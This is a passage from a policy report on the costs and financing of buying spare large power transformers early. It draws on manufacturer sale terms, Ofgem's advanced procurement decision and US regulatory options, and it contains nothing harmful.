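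Early buyers risk paying for equipment that nobody needs. Virginia Transformer Corp's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2026) requires buyers to pay 30 percent with the order, 30 percent when the drawings arrive and 40 percent at shipment. A buyer who cancels owes 30 percent of the price, or 45 percent once the drawings are complete, and more after construction begins. On a $10 million transformer, canceling would cost $3 million at first and $4.5 million after the drawings. Delaying delivery incurs a 30 percent rescheduling fee, and the company doesn't allow schedule changes after it starts on the windings.

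Suppose the ten utilities order eight extra spares for $80 million and then cancel all of them before the drawings are finished. They lose $24 million and own nothing. If they keep the order, they can use the transformers when old ones fail. At the failure rate of 1 percent a year used earlier, the group loses 0.6 transformers a year and would use up eight in about 13 years:

8 ÷ 0.6 = 13.3

The cost of buying early is therefore closer to the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At an assumed 7 percent, that is $5.6 million a year for the eight spares, or $1.40 for each of the group's four million customers. Storage and guarding would add to this, and the utilities would also have to keep moisture out of the stored transformers and test them regularly.

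Virginia Transformer charges 2.5 percent of a transformer's value for every 30 days it stores a finished unit, or about $3 million a year on a $10 million transformer, so a utility that buys spares needs its own warehouse. The standard warranty also ends 18 months after shipment at the latest, so a spare that spends two years in storage has no warranty when crews first switch it on. Buyers can negotiate a longer warranty and should do so before they sign.

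Britain has tried to work out whether early purchases pay off. Ofgem's *Decision on an Advanced Procurement Mechanism in Electricity Transmission* (2025) lets three transmission companies spend about £4 billion on reserving factory capacity years before they have confirmed each project. Ofgem assumed that the companies might waste up to 10 percent of it, or £0.4 billion, and added up to £0.64 billion for making customers pay sooner. It compared this with £8 billion that Britain could save in 2030 by finishing its planned grid on time, because a weak grid forces operators to pay some power plants to cut output and others to replace them. The scheme pays for itself if it secures about an eighth of that saving:

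(0.4 + 0.64) ÷ 8 = 0.13

Ofgem rounded this to 15 percent and thought the scheme very likely to do better. The companies can spend at most 20 percent of the expected contract cost over any three years, so £4 billion in deposits could reserve equipment worth about £20 billion. Ofgem expects most of the money to go on equipment that companies can move between projects or specify later, and it individually reviews purchases tied to one project. In April 2026 the companies asked for about £1.35 billion more for such purchases, and in July Ofgem proposed to allow £850 million across 22 projects.

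An American regulator could copy the method and the safeguards, but the benefits would be different. Britain expects to save money every year once its new lines are working, while an emergency spare may never prevent a blackout. The regulator would have to estimate the chance of needing it. If having the spare would prevent $100 million in losses, and holding it costs $700,000 a year, the purchase breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.7 percent:

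0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.007

A single ordinary failure would usually cost customers far less than that, because power can take another route. The case for extra spares therefore depends on events that destroy several transformers at once, such as an attack, a war or a severe solar storm. Ordinary failures lower the net cost of a spare, because it will eventually replace a transformer that fails.

Some defenses are much easier than others to justify without an AI emergency. Generators and fuel contracts help after hurricanes, and Ukraine has shown the value of barriers and spare equipment in war. Blocking devices would be useful in a solar storm, though only at exposed sites. Walls stop gunfire, which some substations have faced but most never will. Protection against the fast part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse has the least everyday value, and it makes more sense in new substations than as a retrofit.

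Early action can also harm other buyers. Some companies told Ofgem that its scheme would favor the established transmission owners over wind farm developers and others who need the same equipment. Ofgem answered that the British companies were too small a share of the world market to distort it much. A hundred additional large transformers for the United States would take nearly two years of full production at Siemens Energy's Charlotte factory. Utilities would do less harm by spreading such an order over several years and factories. Ofgem also acknowledged that companies might lock in prices at the peak of the market. That is a real possibility in the United States, where prices have risen sharply and new factories are due to open before 2030.

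### Who has to pay and decide

Customers pay for most of this work through their bills. Ofgem expects its scheme to cost up to £1 to £4 per household a year and to raise bills two to seven years earlier than otherwise. Ofgem alone could approve that for all of Great Britain, but in the United States the state commissions and FERC would each have to approve their own share.

Some states already let utilities charge for equipment before it starts operating. In May 2026, Oklahoma's regulators voted 2–1 to approve $1.2 billion in projects for one utility. KGOU's *PSO to invest $1.2 billion in new energy projects* (2026) reports that the utility may bill customers for two gas-fired units during construction, once it has local zoning approval. State law requires the commission to allow such billing for gas projects. A legislature could extend the same treatment to deposits on spare transformers,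 with a cap like Ofgem's to limit how many canceled orders customers pay for.

The Oklahoma regulators also intended large electricity users, such as data centers, to pay most of the cost. They could pay most of the cost of spare transformers too, because data centers add to the demand that lengthens the wait for transformers and would lose a lot of money in a long blackout. Households could reasonably object to paying the whole bill.

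Money for spare transformers may be easier to find than factory time to build them. Shareholder-owned utilities planned to invest more than $1.1 trillion between 2025 and 2029, according to a trade association projection cited by National Law Review. A hundred spares at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of that planned investment. But no single utility has much reason to buy spares for a national emergency, since its customers would pay for transformers that might replace another utility's. Utilities can share the cost through an industry pool, and FERC could help by confirming in advance that transmission owners will recover it.

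The federal government would have to act on what no utility will pay for, such as a stock of core steel or extra factory capacity. It already has the legal power to do so under the Defense Production Act. Congress could also create a reserve, but proposals differ on what the government would buy. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service described an option in which the government buys distribution transformers, the small units near homes, whenever private orders fall below a quota. This option would not help a substation that lost its largest transformer.

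Other decisions need no federal or state action. A utility's own engineers can draw up barrier plans this winter, and its managers can stop scrapping usable transformers. A hospital or waterworks can sign a fuel contract as soon as its board finds the money.
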